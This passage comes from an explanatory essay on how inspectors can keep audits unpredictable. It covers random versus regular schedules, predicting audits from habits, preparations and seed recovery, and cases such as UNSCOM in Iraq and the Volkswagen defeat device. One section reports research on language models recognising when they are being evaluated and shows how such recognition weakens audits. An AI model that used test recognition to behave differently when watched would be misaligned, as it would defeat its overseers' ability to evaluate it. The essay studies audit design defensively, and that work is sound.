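*A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) compares the same set of random audits with and without secrecy, which neither of the studies above could do. It uses a simulation modelled loosely on the reports that large online platforms must make under the EU's Digital Services Act. A firm reports a number between 0 and 1 in each of 12 rounds, and an auditor checks four rounds picked at random. A dishonest report adds 0.05 to the true value. When the report covers 1,000 cases and the value is near 0.5, the auditor tolerates a difference of about 0.031, so it catches any inflated report it checks.

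When the auditor disclosed the draw, the firm reported honestly in the four audited rounds and inflated the other eight reports. The auditor didn't catch it in any of 30 runs. Auditing every round after the first suspicious result did no better when the firm knew the initial audit dates, because the firm was honest on those dates and never triggered the extra audits.

When the draw was private, Burnat and Davidson tried two simple substitutes for this strategy. One firm inflated every report, and the auditor caught it after 1.3 rounds on average. The other guessed which four rounds the auditor would check and reported honestly only in those, and the auditor caught it after 2.1 rounds on average. Neither firm escaped in any of the 30 runs.

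These results were almost inevitable. There are 495 ways to pick four rounds out of 12, and the guessing firm escapes only if it picks the same four as the auditor. Both firms also inflated at least eight reports, which is reckless when a third of all reports will be audited. A firm that inflated only one report would escape two times in three. As in Dresher's game, a firm that saw each audit happen could do better still by inflating only after the auditor had used up its quota, when an average of 1.6 rounds would remain.

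The simulation has no payoffs, so it doesn't show whether any of these strategies would be worthwhile. A firm that inflates one report at random would lose on average if the penalty were four times the gain, as in the earlier examples, but would profit on average if the two were equal. Burnat and Davidson do not calculate either side's best response or look for an equilibrium. They use synthetic data and assume the auditor can learn the exact true value. Detection also has no consequences in the simulation, so a firm that inflates every report continues to do so after the auditor catches it.

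Secrecy does not help if the audit is too weak. In another test, the firm based its report on 100 cases instead of 1,000. This widened the auditor's tolerance to about 0.098, so an inflation of 0.05 passed even in audited rounds. A minimum sample size solved the problem, although it would also penalise an honest firm with few cases to report.

### When regular inspections are better

Knowing the date helps the inspectee much less if the inspector can uncover earlier violations. *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?* (Ball and Knoepfle, 2023) looks for the cheapest inspections that keep someone working on a project. Work may lead to a breakthrough that completes the project, while shirking may cause a breakdown that ends it. The inspector commits to a policy and terminates the project if an inspection finds any shirking. In the basic model, an inspection reveals all past shirking,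 however brief.

If work speeds up breakthroughs more than it prevents breakdowns, as in a start-up company, regular inspections are cheapest. An inspectee who works may well finish before the next inspection, and then the inspector doesn't have to pay for it. One who shirks is more likely to be inspected. Random timing would make some inspections earlier, when fewer of the inspectees who work have finished.

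For example, suppose that while the project lasts, the inspectee earns the same income whether or not it works. Work produces breakthroughs at an average rate of one per period, there are no breakdowns, and both sides discount the future at a rate of 1 per period. The inspector can then keep the inspectee working with an inspection every 0.69 periods, or with random inspections that come once per period on average. In either case, an inspectee who shirks until the next inspection gets the same average payoff as one who always works. The regular inspections are closer together, but their expected discounted cost is lower, at 0.33 times the cost of an immediate inspection, compared with 0.5 times for the random ones.

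The result reverses if work mainly prevents breakdowns, as when a bank manages its risks. Someone who shirks may cause a breakdown before a late inspection, so some chance of an early inspection is better. But if the chance of inspection were concentrated at the start, the inspectee could work until that period had passed and then shirk. The best policy is therefore to inspect at random with the same probability at every moment. If breakthroughs and breakdowns are equally sensitive to work, regular and random inspections are equally good.

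These results depend on evidence of shirking lasting until the inspection. In Ball and Knoepfle's main model, an inspectee who has left such evidence cannot remove it or make up for it by working harder before the inspection. The air monitors recorded only the particles present on the day they ran, so pollution on the other five days left no evidence for them to record. A known date is also riskier with a more capable inspectee, which may be better at removing evidence in time.

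Ball and Knoepfle also consider inspections that can miss past shirking because it does not always leave evidence. A second inspection soon after the first is then unlikely to find anything new, so the inspector has a reason to space them out. Regular inspections remain best unless breakdowns are much more sensitive to work than breakthroughs are. In that case, it is best to wait a fixed period after each inspection and then time the next one randomly. Nursing homes have a similar period without inspections, but they can use it to cut staff and then recover before the next visit.

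An inspector may also prefer regular visits because they keep its information up to date. Random timing leaves some long gaps, during which the last result becomes less informative. In the nursing-home model, random timing reduces the regulator's information by only 1.5 percentage points. Gandhi and colleagues calculate that the regulator would have to value each point at about 62 lives a year to prefer the current timing over random timing.

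Older work on nuclear safeguards, where inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, also supports regular inspections. One analysis of three broad classes of randomized schedule found that, in two of them, no schedule had a shorter average time to detection than regular inspections. Arithmetic helps explain this. If a diversion begins just after an inspection, the average wait for the next one is the average interval, whether the intervals are regular or random. If it begins at a moment unrelated to the schedule, regular six-month intervals give an average wait of three months. Random intervals with the same average give a longer wait, because the diversion is more likely to begin in a long gap than in a short one. If an inspection is equally likely at every moment, the average wait is six months.

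Average detection time is a suitable measure if the diversion stays detectable and each month of delay does similar harm, but a poor one if the state can finish a weapon or remove the evidence before the inspectors arrive. In *A Model for Randomized Unannounced Inspections at Any Time*, Lu instead sets goals for timeliness and probability of detection, and estimates that random inspections could meet them with possibly significant savings. In *A Scheme for Randomized Inspections*, Lu and Teichmann argue that unpredictability makes inspections more effective and less intrusive.

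The older analysis also considered the probability of detecting a diversion in time, and found regular inspections best only if the inspector can make enough of them. Suppose a diversion must be detected within a month. Monthly inspections always achieve this. If the inspector can make only four a year and does so quarterly on known dates, a diversion that begins in the first two months after an inspection can go undetected for at least a month. The analysis recommends keeping the regular opportunities but using each with a fixed probability. In this example, the inspector would inspect at the end of each month with probability 1/3. Every diversion that lasts a month then has a 1/3 chance of being detected in time, whenever it begins. This is above the deterrence threshold of 0.2 in the earlier example, as long as the state cannot predict which months the inspector will choose.

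## Inferring the audit from the inspector's behaviour

Even if an inspector publishes no dates and keeps no regular interval, the inspectee may predict or detect an audit. It may guess the date from the inspector's habits, see the preparations or recognise the audit once it begins.

### Habits in choices made "at random"

Suppose an inspector tries to audit one day in five at random, but feels that two audits in a row would look odd. It audits only 5% of the time on the day after an audit and 23.75% of the time on other days, which keeps the average at 20%. With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 4, that average meets the deterrence threshold. But an inspectee that violates only on the day after an audit gains an average of 0.95 − 0.05 × 4 = 0.75 per violation.

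People who try to be random often avoid repetition. In *Generation of Random Sequences by Human Subjects* (1972), Wagenaar reviewed experiments on how well people do this and found systematic departures from randomness in nearly all of them. The most common was switching too often between alternatives, although the experiments differed in design and did not all find the same bias.

A simple program can exploit such habits by counting what followed each possible run of the last few choices. If someone choosing between left and right has gone right after "left, left" in 14 cases out of 20, the program predicts right the next time "left, left" occurs. When audits are rare, "no audit" is the most common choice after almost any run, so predicting it doesn't help the inspectee much. The inspectee should instead look for the run after which audits have been rarest.

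Longer runs can reveal subtler habits, but they take longer to learn. There are only four possible runs of two days but 1,024 of ten days, most of which will seldom occur. A capable inspectee may already know some common habits, because it can study how other people choose before it meets this inspector.

Engineers at Bell Laboratories built predictors of this kind in the 1950s from relays (electrically operated switches). *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot* (Hagelbarger, 1956) describes a machine that played matching pennies against people and won about 53% of nearly 10,000 rounds, far more than luck would explain. Claude Shannon built a simpler one. According to Boing Boing's *can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023), it secretly predicted whether a person would move a lever left or right, and scored a point if it was correct.

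Shannon's machine stored very little. It recorded whether the player had won each of the last two rounds and whether the player had changed sides between them, which makes eight possible situations. For each situation, it also recorded whether the player then changed sides or stayed. If the player had done the same thing the last two times a situation came up, the machine predicted the player would do it again. Otherwise it chose at random. Bailey, who wrote a modern version, reports that Shannon built such machines to show that people are bad at behaving randomly.

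A forecast that is right 53% of the time raises the audit rate needed for deterrence only from 20% to 22%. But Hagelbarger's machine had a tiny memory and played most of its opponents only briefly. An inspectee with years of records and far more computing power should do better, though nobody can say how much better without knowing the inspector.

Some researchers reply that people randomize better when they have a reason to. In *Generation of Random Series in Two-Person Strictly Competitive Games* (1992), Rapoport and Budescu found that people playing matching pennies against each other made more random choices than people trying to imitate a series of coin tosses. Expertise seems to help too. In *Minimax Play at Wimbledon* (2001), Walker and Wooders studied where professional tennis players aimed their serves in ten important matches. They found no difference in a player's success rate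 between the two sides, as game theory predicts for good mixed strategies. If one side had been more successful, the player should have served to it more often. The players still switched sides somewhat too often, but less so than people in laboratory experiments.

Inspectors have a much harder time than tennis players learning that they have become predictable. A player with a predictable serve starts losing points within minutes, but an inspector with predictable habits finds nothing wrong in any audit, which is also what it would find if everyone were complying.

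The obvious remedy is to let a device choose the site. Even ordinary dice don't tend to avoid repeats, and better sources of randomness exist for opponents who might study the dice. But the device helps only if the inspector accepts its choices, so the rule has to forbid overrides, even well-meant ones. If the inspector rejects any draw that repeats the previous day's site, each site is safe on the day after its own audit. If an official may ask for a second draw whenever a favoured site comes up, that site's chance of an audit falls from 20% to 4%.

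That rule has a drawback, because an inspector may have good reason to suspect a particular site. The inspector can keep a separate budget for audits based on suspicion and add them to the random ones. The extra audits can then only raise a site's chance of being audited. If they came out of the random budget, the inspectee could create suspicion at one site to draw inspectors away from another.

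### Language models as auditors

An inspector might leave the choice to a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. Recent measurements suggest that this would be worse than using dice. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), researchers asked a model 200 times for each of several kinds of random choice. The table shows the results and adds the min-entropy, which measures how hard the answer is to guess.

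| Request | Favourite answer | Share of answers | Min-entropy in bits | Min-entropy of a fair draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number from 1 to 100 | 42 | 78% | 0.36 | 6.64 |
| Number from 1 to 10 | 7 | 97% | 0.04 | 3.32 |
| Letter from A to Z | G | 47% | 1.09 | 4.70 |
| Coin toss | Heads | 85% | 0.23 | 1 |

Suppose an inspector asks this model to pick one of ten sites, and the penalty is nine times the gain, so the deterrence threshold is 10%. A fair draw would be just enough to deter a violation at every site. The model would send the inspector to site 7 almost every time, and each of the other nine would face an audit about one time in 300 on average. A violation at one of those nine would have an expected payoff of about 97% of the full gain.

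Forbidding the model's favourite number does not make its choice unpredictable. When told not to pick 42, the model picked 37 in 52% of calls. Models from five other families also had favourite numbers between 1 and 100: 73, 47, 53, 42 and 1.

Language models contain a random step. The model calculates a probability for each possible next word or number, and software then picks one at random using those probabilities. If the model gives a single answer 97% of the probability, the software will almost always pick that answer.

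Much of this bias comes from the way developers turn a language model into an assistant. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) compares models before and after instruction tuning, which trains them to follow requests. The number choices became less uniform after tuning in all 15 usable pairs. Many tuned models also favour the same numbers. The most common choice from 1 to 5 was 3 in 30 of 33 combinations of model and test condition, and the most common choice from 1 to 10 was 7 in 28 of the 33. An inspectee could therefore make a good guess at the choices of an automated auditor that it had never observed.

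How predictable a model's answers are depends on the request. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that several models' coin tosses were nearly fair in one language but gave almost the same answer every time in another. When asked for a four-digit PIN, most models spread their answers almost evenly over the 10,000 possibilities. An inspector could in principle convert such a PIN into a choice of site, but an even spread does not prove that the next answer is secret. An inspectee with its own copy of the model and the request could calculate how likely each answer was, and small changes in the request might change those probabilities.

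How a model is asked for random choices also matters. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) tested 11 models on 15 probability distributions, and *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* notes that the results differed between numbers produced in a batch and numbers from separate requests. A model that writes a whole year's schedule at once can use its earlier choices to avoid repeating them, as people do. If it starts afresh each morning, without access to those choices, it may return to the one it tends to make most often. An inspector who has tested only one of these arrangements therefore knows little about the other.

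According to *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026), the strongest models produce reasonably good random numbers if they use a software tool or work through the steps of a pseudo-random generator, a fixed algorithm that stretches a short seed into a long sequence. A model that works through the steps must also keep track of the generator's state between requests. Such a draw is only as secret as the seed, because the model adds no unpredictability of its own. An automated auditor should get its draw from a separate device and, like a human auditor, have no power to change it.

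### Predicting a single choice

Counting past choices works only if the inspector chooses repeatedly. If the inspector makes only one important choice, a sufficiently capable observer might still predict it from the inspector's brain.

Neuroscientists have done this to a limited extent. In the 1980s, Benjamin Libet and colleagues asked people to flex a wrist whenever they liked and to note when they felt the urge. *Scientific Challenges to Free Will and Moral Responsibility* recounts that participants reported the urge about 200 milliseconds before the movement, but a change in the brain's electrical activity began about 550 milliseconds before it. This signal concerned when a movement would come, whereas an inspectee would usually want to know which of several sites the inspector would choose.

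Soon and colleagues later studied a choice between two actions. Participants decided freely when to press a button and whether to use the left or right index finger, while a scanner measured blood flow in their brains. *Free Will and Neuroscience* explains that the researchers trained a classifier on brain activity that preceded left and right presses, then tested it on new data. *Timing and awareness of movement decisions* reports that the classifier was 55–60% accurate up to seven seconds before the time at which participants said they became aware of deciding.

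A forecast that is right 60% of the time would raise the necessary audit rate from 20% to 27%. In practice, the inspectee would have to get the inspector into a scanner, and would then have only a few seconds to use the forecast. The participants also had nothing to lose by being predictable. *Free will debates* points out that the early activity can be interpreted in more than one way and need not be an unconscious decision. Some of it could reflect a leaning towards one side that the person might still have overcome, or the memory of earlier presses.

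These experiments do not establish an upper limit on accuracy, because better instruments might reveal more. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked whether physics sets such a limit. A perfect predictor would need a sufficiently detailed copy of the person's brain, made without destroying or greatly disturbing the original. If the connections and activity of brain cells record everything that matters to a decision, nothing in known physics rules this out. But quantum mechanics forbids exact copying of an unknown quantum state. If the brain amplifies microscopic quantum details until they affect decisions, a predictor might never get the information it needs. Aaronson regards whether brains amplify details in this way as an open question.

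His essay also concerns a stronger kind of unpredictability than an inspector needs. Aaronson doubts that ordinary quantum randomness would amount to free will, because physicists can calculate the probabilities of quantum events exactly. He is interested in events whose probabilities are not known. An inspector publishes the audit probability anyway, and deterrence requires only that the inspectee cannot predict audits better than that probability allows.

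The inspector can therefore avoid the question by using a randomizing device and running it shortly before the audit. Someone who does not yet know which site to audit cannot reveal it through a facial expression, a careless remark or a pattern of brain activity. After the draw, however, the people who must act on it know the site and could leak it until the audit begins.

### Preparations

An inspector's preparations can reveal even a perfectly random choice. The United Nations had this problem in Iraq. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council created a Special Commission, UNSCOM, to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The *Compendium of Iraq's Proscribed Weapons Programmes* (2007) by UNMOVIC, which replaced UNSCOM, records that an agreement of May 1991 gave inspectors extensive rights to visit declared and undeclared sites without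 notice.

Although inspectors had the right to arrive without notice, UNSCOM (1999) complained in a report to the Security Council that Iraq had worked hard to "track and predict" its inspections. Iraq seemed to have identified certain periods and places in which inspections would happen, and in many instances this eliminated the risk that inspectors would discover prohibited items or undeclared activities. UNSCOM concluded that effective monitoring could not allow "sanctuaries in time". It did not report how often Iraq's predictions were right, so the lost deterrence cannot be calculated from the report.

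UNSCOM also had information that Iraq's Special Security Organization played a key role in tracking and watching the inspectors. Charles Duelfer, a former senior UNSCOM official, told the Washington File (2002), a US government news service, that Iraq compiled profiles of the inspectors and their expertise, followed their travel long before they reached the country and gathered intelligence on how they planned inspections. The Heritage Foundation's *Disarming Iraq* adds that Iraqi agents bugged inspectors' hotel rooms, conference rooms and offices, and also targeted them in Bahrain and New York. That is a secondary account from a US think tank, but it is consistent with what UNSCOM and Duelfer reported.

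Observers could see a lot of UNSCOM's work. The commission assembled, trained and briefed its teams at a field office in Bahrain before flying them to Iraq. Its Baghdad office was in the Sheraton Hotel from 1991 to 1994. About 700 experts a year came on short missions, and each specialised in particular kinds of weapon.

An inspectee can learn a great deal about which sites will be visited from the inspectors' specialisms. Suppose a country has 300 sites, 100 each for chemical, biological and missile work, and a team will inspect 20 of them. If the inspectee knows only that a team is coming, each site has a 6.7% chance of a visit. If the inspectee learns that everyone on the team is a biologist, the chance rises to 20% at the biological sites and drops to almost nothing at the other 200.

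Most inspections produce ordinary signs of this kind:

- Travel includes visa applications, flights, hotel bookings, hired vehicles and the direction in which a convoy sets off.
- Staffing includes the number of people called in, their specialisms, and any leave they cancel.
- Equipment may show what the team expects to find, as sampling kits do.
- Requests for site plans, escorts, documents or access to a computer system may name the target outright.

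A White House paper on the inspections of 2002–03 contains a similar list, alleging that Iraqi security officers tracked the inspectors' number, expertise, equipment, vehicles, location and heading. The paper was part of the case for war, and its claims about hidden weapons proved wrong, so it is weak evidence of what Iraq did. But the list is a plausible description of what an inspectee could observe.

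These signs don't have to be certain to be useful. If inspectors book hotel rooms before nine in ten audits, and similar bookings appear before only one in ten unaudited days, the absence of a booking is as informative as the 90% accurate forecast discussed earlier.

Even so, inspections in Iraq seem to have deterred a good deal. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* credits the monitoring system with stopping the prohibited missile projects that Iraq had tried to conceal in 1992 and 1993. Iraq resumed prohibited missile work only between 1999 and 2002, when no UN inspectors were in the country. Senior Iraqis also told interviewers that the inspections had been a deterrent, including Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes before he defected in 1995.

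This is an inspection body's assessment of its own system, and sanctions and military threats also influenced Iraq. But monitoring could succeed even if Iraq predicted many visits. UNSCOM had identified about 50 points in missile production through which important components had to pass, and it kept most of them under continuous camera surveillance, which left no gap between audits to exploit at those points. A factory is also hard to hide within a few hours. Documents, computer files and small pieces of equipment are much easier to move, and inspectors regularly found them missing.

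### Making preparations uninformative

An inspector can reduce these leaks by making the draw as late as possible. If the device chooses the site only when the team is on the road, earlier surveillance cannot reveal it. But the team's departure still shows that an audit is coming, and its specialists and equipment may narrow down the place. Preparations therefore have to look the same whether or not an audit follows, and whichever site the device picks.

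If every audit needs visible preparation, a day without preparation is certain to be safe for a violation. The inspector therefore has to prepare every day and let the device decide whether the audit goes ahead. Dummy preparations on half of the unaudited days would leave the other half as safe as before. If preparation accounts for a quarter of the cost of an audit, and the inspector completes audits on 20% of days, the regime costs 40% as much as a full audit every day. Without the need for disguise, it would cost 20% as much. The inspector can prepare less often only if a violation takes longer than the gap between preparations.

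UNSCOM's proposals would have moved inspectors closer to constant preparation. Adding regional bases in Mosul and Basra to the one in Baghdad would have put nearly all the listed sites within two hours of a base. Aircraft could have taken teams of ten or more, with their vehicles, straight from Bahrain to any working airfield in Iraq. Inspectors who live near the sites don't need to apply for visas or book flights before each visit, so an observer has fewer signs to watch for.

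Even two hours can give the inspectee enough time to hide a violation. UNSCOM described missing files, cleaned-out rooms and purged computers at sites under inspection, and convoys that moved in direct reaction to its inspections in 1997. With a late draw, the inspectee can still remove or destroy evidence after the destination becomes obvious and before the inspectors enter. A late draw is therefore most useful against violations that are slow to conceal.

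In an audit of records, the inspector can hide the selection more cheaply by requesting the same files from all 1,000 units and examining only those from the 200 that the device selects. The request then reveals nothing about the selection, but the inspectee may still infer it if they can see which files the auditors open or which questions they ask. The inspector must also pay to collect and store files from the other 800 units, which it may never read.

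### Recognising the audit when it begins

An inspectee that can change its conduct quickly can wait until it recognises an audit instead of having to predict one. According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, Volkswagen did this with software that detected when certain diesel cars were undergoing an emissions test and turned their emissions controls fully on only during the test. The cars met the standard in the laboratory, but in normal driving they emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the permitted level.

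The US and Californian authorities announced the case on 18 September 2015. Their first allegations concerned four-cylinder diesels from the model years 2009 to 2015, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. Automotive Fleet's *VW, Audi Diesels Circumvented Clean-Air Regs* (2015) put the number of cars at about 482,000.

Picking cars or test dates at random would have made no difference. Even if the inspector had kept its draw secret until the test began, each car would still have been clean during the test and dirty afterwards. An inspectee that always recognises a test knows that the chance of an audit is 1 during the test and 0 at every other time. Nursing homes need weeks to change their staffing, but software can change a car's behaviour at once.

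Developers of AI systems face a similar problem when they test how language models behave, because a model may be able to tell a test from ordinary use. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) mentions an early example in which Anthropic's model Claude 3 Opus remarked, without prompting, that it might be undergoing a test. It also cites work in which a later model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, recognised tests of its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) and often understood exactly what they were for.

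Other studies look for the distinction in the model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on this activity to tell evaluation prompts from ordinary ones. At the best layer, the probe achieved an AUROC above 0.7 in all six models. AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a random evaluation prompt a higher score than a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of the same width and the two kinds of prompt are equally common, an AUROC of 0.7 corresponds to sorting about 64% of prompts correctly.

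The result shows that the information is present in the models, but not that it affects their behaviour. A probe can also succeed because test questions differ in style from what ordinary users write, even if the model does not represent that it is being tested. This should reassure an inspector only a little, because an inspectee could exploit any difference in style.

Evaluation awareness also appears to increase with model size. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that the ability to recognize tests grew with size according to a power law, across models that included the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. These models are much weaker than the best current ones. The trend suggests that stronger models will be harder to test without their noticing, but it comes from a limited range of sizes and may not continue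 at the same rate.

Training can change how often the same model's written reasoning refers to being evaluated. In one experimental training run, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, measured a rise from 2% to 20.6%. But a model may recognise a test without writing so, or mention the possibility and behave no differently.

A simple calculation shows what such a rise could mean for an audit regime. Suppose an inspectee recognises a share r of audits, never mistakes ordinary work for an audit, and violates whenever it has not recognised one. If the inspector audits with probability p, the chance of an audit when the inspectee has recognised nothing is

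p(1 − r) / (1 − pr).

The audit rate needed for deterrence rises slowly at first, then quickly, as the inspectee recognises a larger share of audits. With a deterrence threshold of 0.2, the inspector needs an audit rate of 20.3% if the inspectee recognises 2% of audits, 24% if it recognises 20.6%, and 71% if it recognises 90%. If the inspectee recognises every audit, only auditing everything deters it.

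The formula also shows that false alarms help the inspector, because an inspectee that often mistakes ordinary work for an audit will comply more often than it needs to. Making ordinary work resemble an audit can therefore be as useful as disguising the audits.

The EPA tried to make its tests harder to recognise. The Auto Channel's *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement* (2015) reports that, a week after the Volkswagen announcement, the agency told manufacturers it was adding evaluations designed to look for defeat devices. NACS's *EPA Will Road Test All New Vehicles to Check Emissions* (2015) says the agency would no longer rely only on laboratory tests. A road test differs from normal driving in fewer ways than a laboratory test does.

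This remedy becomes less reliable as the inspectee becomes more capable. Even if the inspector sees no difference between a test and ordinary use, a more observant inspectee might. The inspector would also find this failure hard to notice, because an inspectee that recognised the tests would pass them.

The alternative is to audit ordinary work instead of staging a test. If all work leaves a reliable record and the device selects some of it for examination afterwards, nothing distinguishes the selected work while the inspectee is doing it. But the inspector then learns only about situations that arise in normal use. An emergency that occurs once in ten years may never be sampled, so an inspector who wants to know how the inspectee would act in one still has to stage it convincingly.

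## Pseudo-random schedules and the recovery of their seeds

An inspectee that learns nothing from the inspector's preparations can still try to predict future audits from the record of past ones. The record is useless for this if the inspector rolled dice for each audit. But a pseudo-random generator determines every audit, past and future, from its seed, so an inspectee that recovers the seed from the record can run the generator itself and learn the rest of the schedule.

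### From a seed to a schedule

The inspector first numbers the units it might audit and chooses a generator. Educated Guesswork's *Verifiably selecting taxpayers for random audit* describes the remaining steps. The inspector feeds the seed into the generator, which produces a series of numbers between 0 and one less than the number of units. Each number selects the unit at that place in the list. The inspector skips any repeated number and stops when it has enough units.

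*Risk Limiting Audit Random Seed* gives an example from an election in Orange County, California, in which a group that included members of the public rolled ten-sided dice to produce the 20-digit seed 92657835917072365834. A program by the cryptographer Ron Rivest then turned this seed and a list of the ballots into a random sequence of ballots to check. Observers can repeat the calculation with a generator based on SHA-256, a public hash function that scrambles an input of any length into a 256-bit output. One simple method is to hash the seed followed by the number 1, treat the output as a number and divide it by the number of ballots. The remainder determines the first ballot. Hashing the seed followed by 2 gives the second, and so on.

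The inspector can also calculate a separate value for each unit. *A “Sum of Square Roots” (SSR) Pseudorandom Sampling Method For Election Audits* (Rivest, 2008) describes a formula that combines a seed, generated by rolling fifteen dice, with each precinct's number to give a value between 0 and 1. For a 5% audit, officials check every precinct whose value is at most 0.05. Rivest calls the method a heuristic and does not prove that its values are hard to predict.

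### How three visits can reveal a schedule

Linear congruential generators are the oldest in common use, and some programming languages still use them by default. Such a generator multiplies its current number by a constant, adds a second constant, divides by a third and keeps the remainder.

Suppose an inspector has 101 sites, numbered 0 to 100, and visits each site that comes up. The rule is

next = (37 × current + 11) mod 101,

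where "mod 101" means the remainder after division by 101. From the seed 5, the generator produces 95, 92, 82, 15, 61 and 46, which looks haphazard enough.

An inspectee that knows the type of generator and the number of sites, but not the multiplier, the added constant or the seed, can predict the whole schedule after seeing the first three visits. Here those visits are to sites 95, 92 and 82, so the steps between them are −3 and −10. Subtracting one site number from the next cancels the added constant, so each step equals the previous one times the multiplier, apart from multiples of 101. Three times the multiplier must therefore leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 101. Since 10 + 101 = 111 = 3 × 37, the multiplier is 37. For the first visit, 37 × 95 leaves a remainder of 81, and the second visit is to site 92, so the added constant is 92 − 81 = 11. The inspectee can now calculate that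 the fourth visit will be to site 15, and can calculate every later visit in the same way.

Keeping the divisor secret would delay this by only one or two visits. The first three steps are −3, −10 and −67. Multiplying the first step by the third and subtracting the square of the second gives 201 − 100 = 101. This quantity is always a multiple of the divisor, and here it equals the divisor.

Real generators of this type use much larger numbers and often output only part of the number they store. The inspectee must then observe more visits and use harder mathematics, but cryptographers have known since the 1980s how to recover the hidden part. Passing statistical tests, such as a check that every site comes up about equally often, does not protect an inspector against this. A sequence can pass many such tests and still follow a rule simple enough to work out by hand.

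### Generators built to resist prediction

A cryptographically secure generator must meet a much stricter standard. No efficient method can predict its next bit from all the bits before it, a requirement that Hubáček, Naor and Ullman (2015), in *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games*, trace to Blum and Micali. In *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness*, Budinich and Fortnow (2011) call a generator that stretches a short seed into n bits unpredictable if every predictor whose size grows no faster than some fixed power of n guesses the next bit with a probability of at most 1/2 + 1/n^c, for every constant c once n is large enough. In 1982, Andrew Yao proved that a generator meets this condition exactly when no efficient test can tell its output from true randomness.

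Such generators exist if and only if one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse, so that an efficient algorithm given a random output almost never finds an input that produces it. Budinich and Fortnow use a construction that shows how the two ideas connect. The seed consists of two random strings, x and y. The generator applies a one-way function to x many times and keeps every intermediate result. From each result it takes one bit, which is 1 if the result and y both have a 1 in an odd number of places, and 0 otherwise. It then releases these bits in reverse order, beginning with the last result. Each new bit therefore comes from an earlier stage of the calculation than the bits the inspectee has already seen, and to predict it the inspectee would in effect have to run the one-way function backwards. (The proof also requires that no two inputs give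 the same output.)

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. They can exist only if some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check, so a proof would settle whether such problems exist, which is one of the largest open questions in mathematics. In practice, inspectors would use a faster generator based on SHA-256 or on AES, the most widely used cipher. People trust these because decades of attempts to break them have failed. Once enough past audits are on record, a schedule from such a generator is only computationally unpredictable.

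### Exploiting a seed before anyone has used it

Before the first audit, the inspectee can list the schedule that each possible seed produces. It has no past draws to compare with these schedules, so it cannot tell which one is real, however much computing power it has. It can still count how many of the schedules include each unit, and violate at the units that appear in the fewest.

Rescorla (2009), in *On the Security of Election Audits with Low Entropy Randomness*, studied this attack on a low-tech method of turning a few dice rolls into a long series of random digits. Officials use the dice to choose a starting point in a printed table of random digits, such as the RAND Corporation's *A Million Random Digits*, and read forward from there. The attacker has the same book but does not know the starting point. However, some precincts appear in the table less often than others by chance,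 and the appearances of a given group of precincts may be bunched together, leaving long stretches without any of them.

Rescorla simulated tables of 200,000 entries for an election with 1,000 precincts. The attacker tampered with 10 precincts, chosen at random from the 20 that appeared least often. The table compares how many precincts officials must audit if the attacker gains nothing from the book with how many they must audit under this attack.

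| Chance of detecting the attack | Audits with a truly random draw | Audits with the table, under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 148 | 190 |
| 90% | 205 | 270 |
| 95% | 258 | 340 |
| 99% | 368 | 540 |

If the officials did not adjust and audited 368 precincts, the attacker's chance of escaping would rise from 1% to about 4%. Rescorla considers this a modest advantage for the attacker, who would still probably be caught, but expensive for the officials, who need 47% more audits to cancel it. Larger tables reduce the advantage. Larger attacks also reduce it, because the attacker runs out of rare precincts.

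He found that cryptographic generators appear safe even with seeds of modest size, and that they are stronger than random-number tables with the same number of possible starting points. He explains that a generator's sequences do not overlap, whereas neighbouring starting points in a table give almost the same list of precincts. Selecting 200 of 1,000 units for audit takes about 223 entries, because some entries repeat, so a table of 200,000 entries contains only about 900 non-overlapping lists.

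If an inspector audits 200 of 1,000 units from such a table, the unit that appears least often will typically have about 154 entries instead of 200, and its chance of an audit will be about 16% instead of 20%. With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 4, a single violation there would gain about 0.2 on average, so it would not be deterred. If the generator had 200,000 possible seeds, the least-audited unit would face a 19.7% chance. If the seed were chosen by rolling 20 ten-sided dice, the shortfall would be less than one part in a billion, and even an inspectee with unlimited computing power could not exploit it. An unused seed of that length therefore gives very nearly unconditional unpredictability if the generator treats all seeds alike.

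Heninger (2010), in *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Election Audits with Low-Entropy Randomness*, asked how hard it is to find the best attack on a table. Suppose the dice select a page of the table and officials audit every precinct on that page. The attacker wants a group of precincts that together appear on as few pages as possible. For large tables, finding one seems to be hard, and the problem is related to a central one in current research on the limits of efficient algorithms. For the same reason, the auditor has no efficient way to check that a table contains no such group, or that its publisher has not planted one.

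A truly random table is still good enough, with high probability, if officials audit more precincts. In Heninger's example, they want an 80% chance of detecting fraud that affects 5% of 5,000 precincts. With a truly random draw, they need to audit 32 precincts and generate more than 275 random bits. With a table of 10 million entries, they need to audit 50 precincts but generate fewer than 18 bits.

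An inspector should not rely on the attacker's problem being hard. Finding the best group of ten precincts may be infeasible, but finding the best single precinct only requires counting. An inspectee also needs only a group good enough to make a violation worthwhile, not the best one. A more capable inspectee may well find better groups than the simple rule in Rescorla's simulations.

### Recovering a seed from past audits

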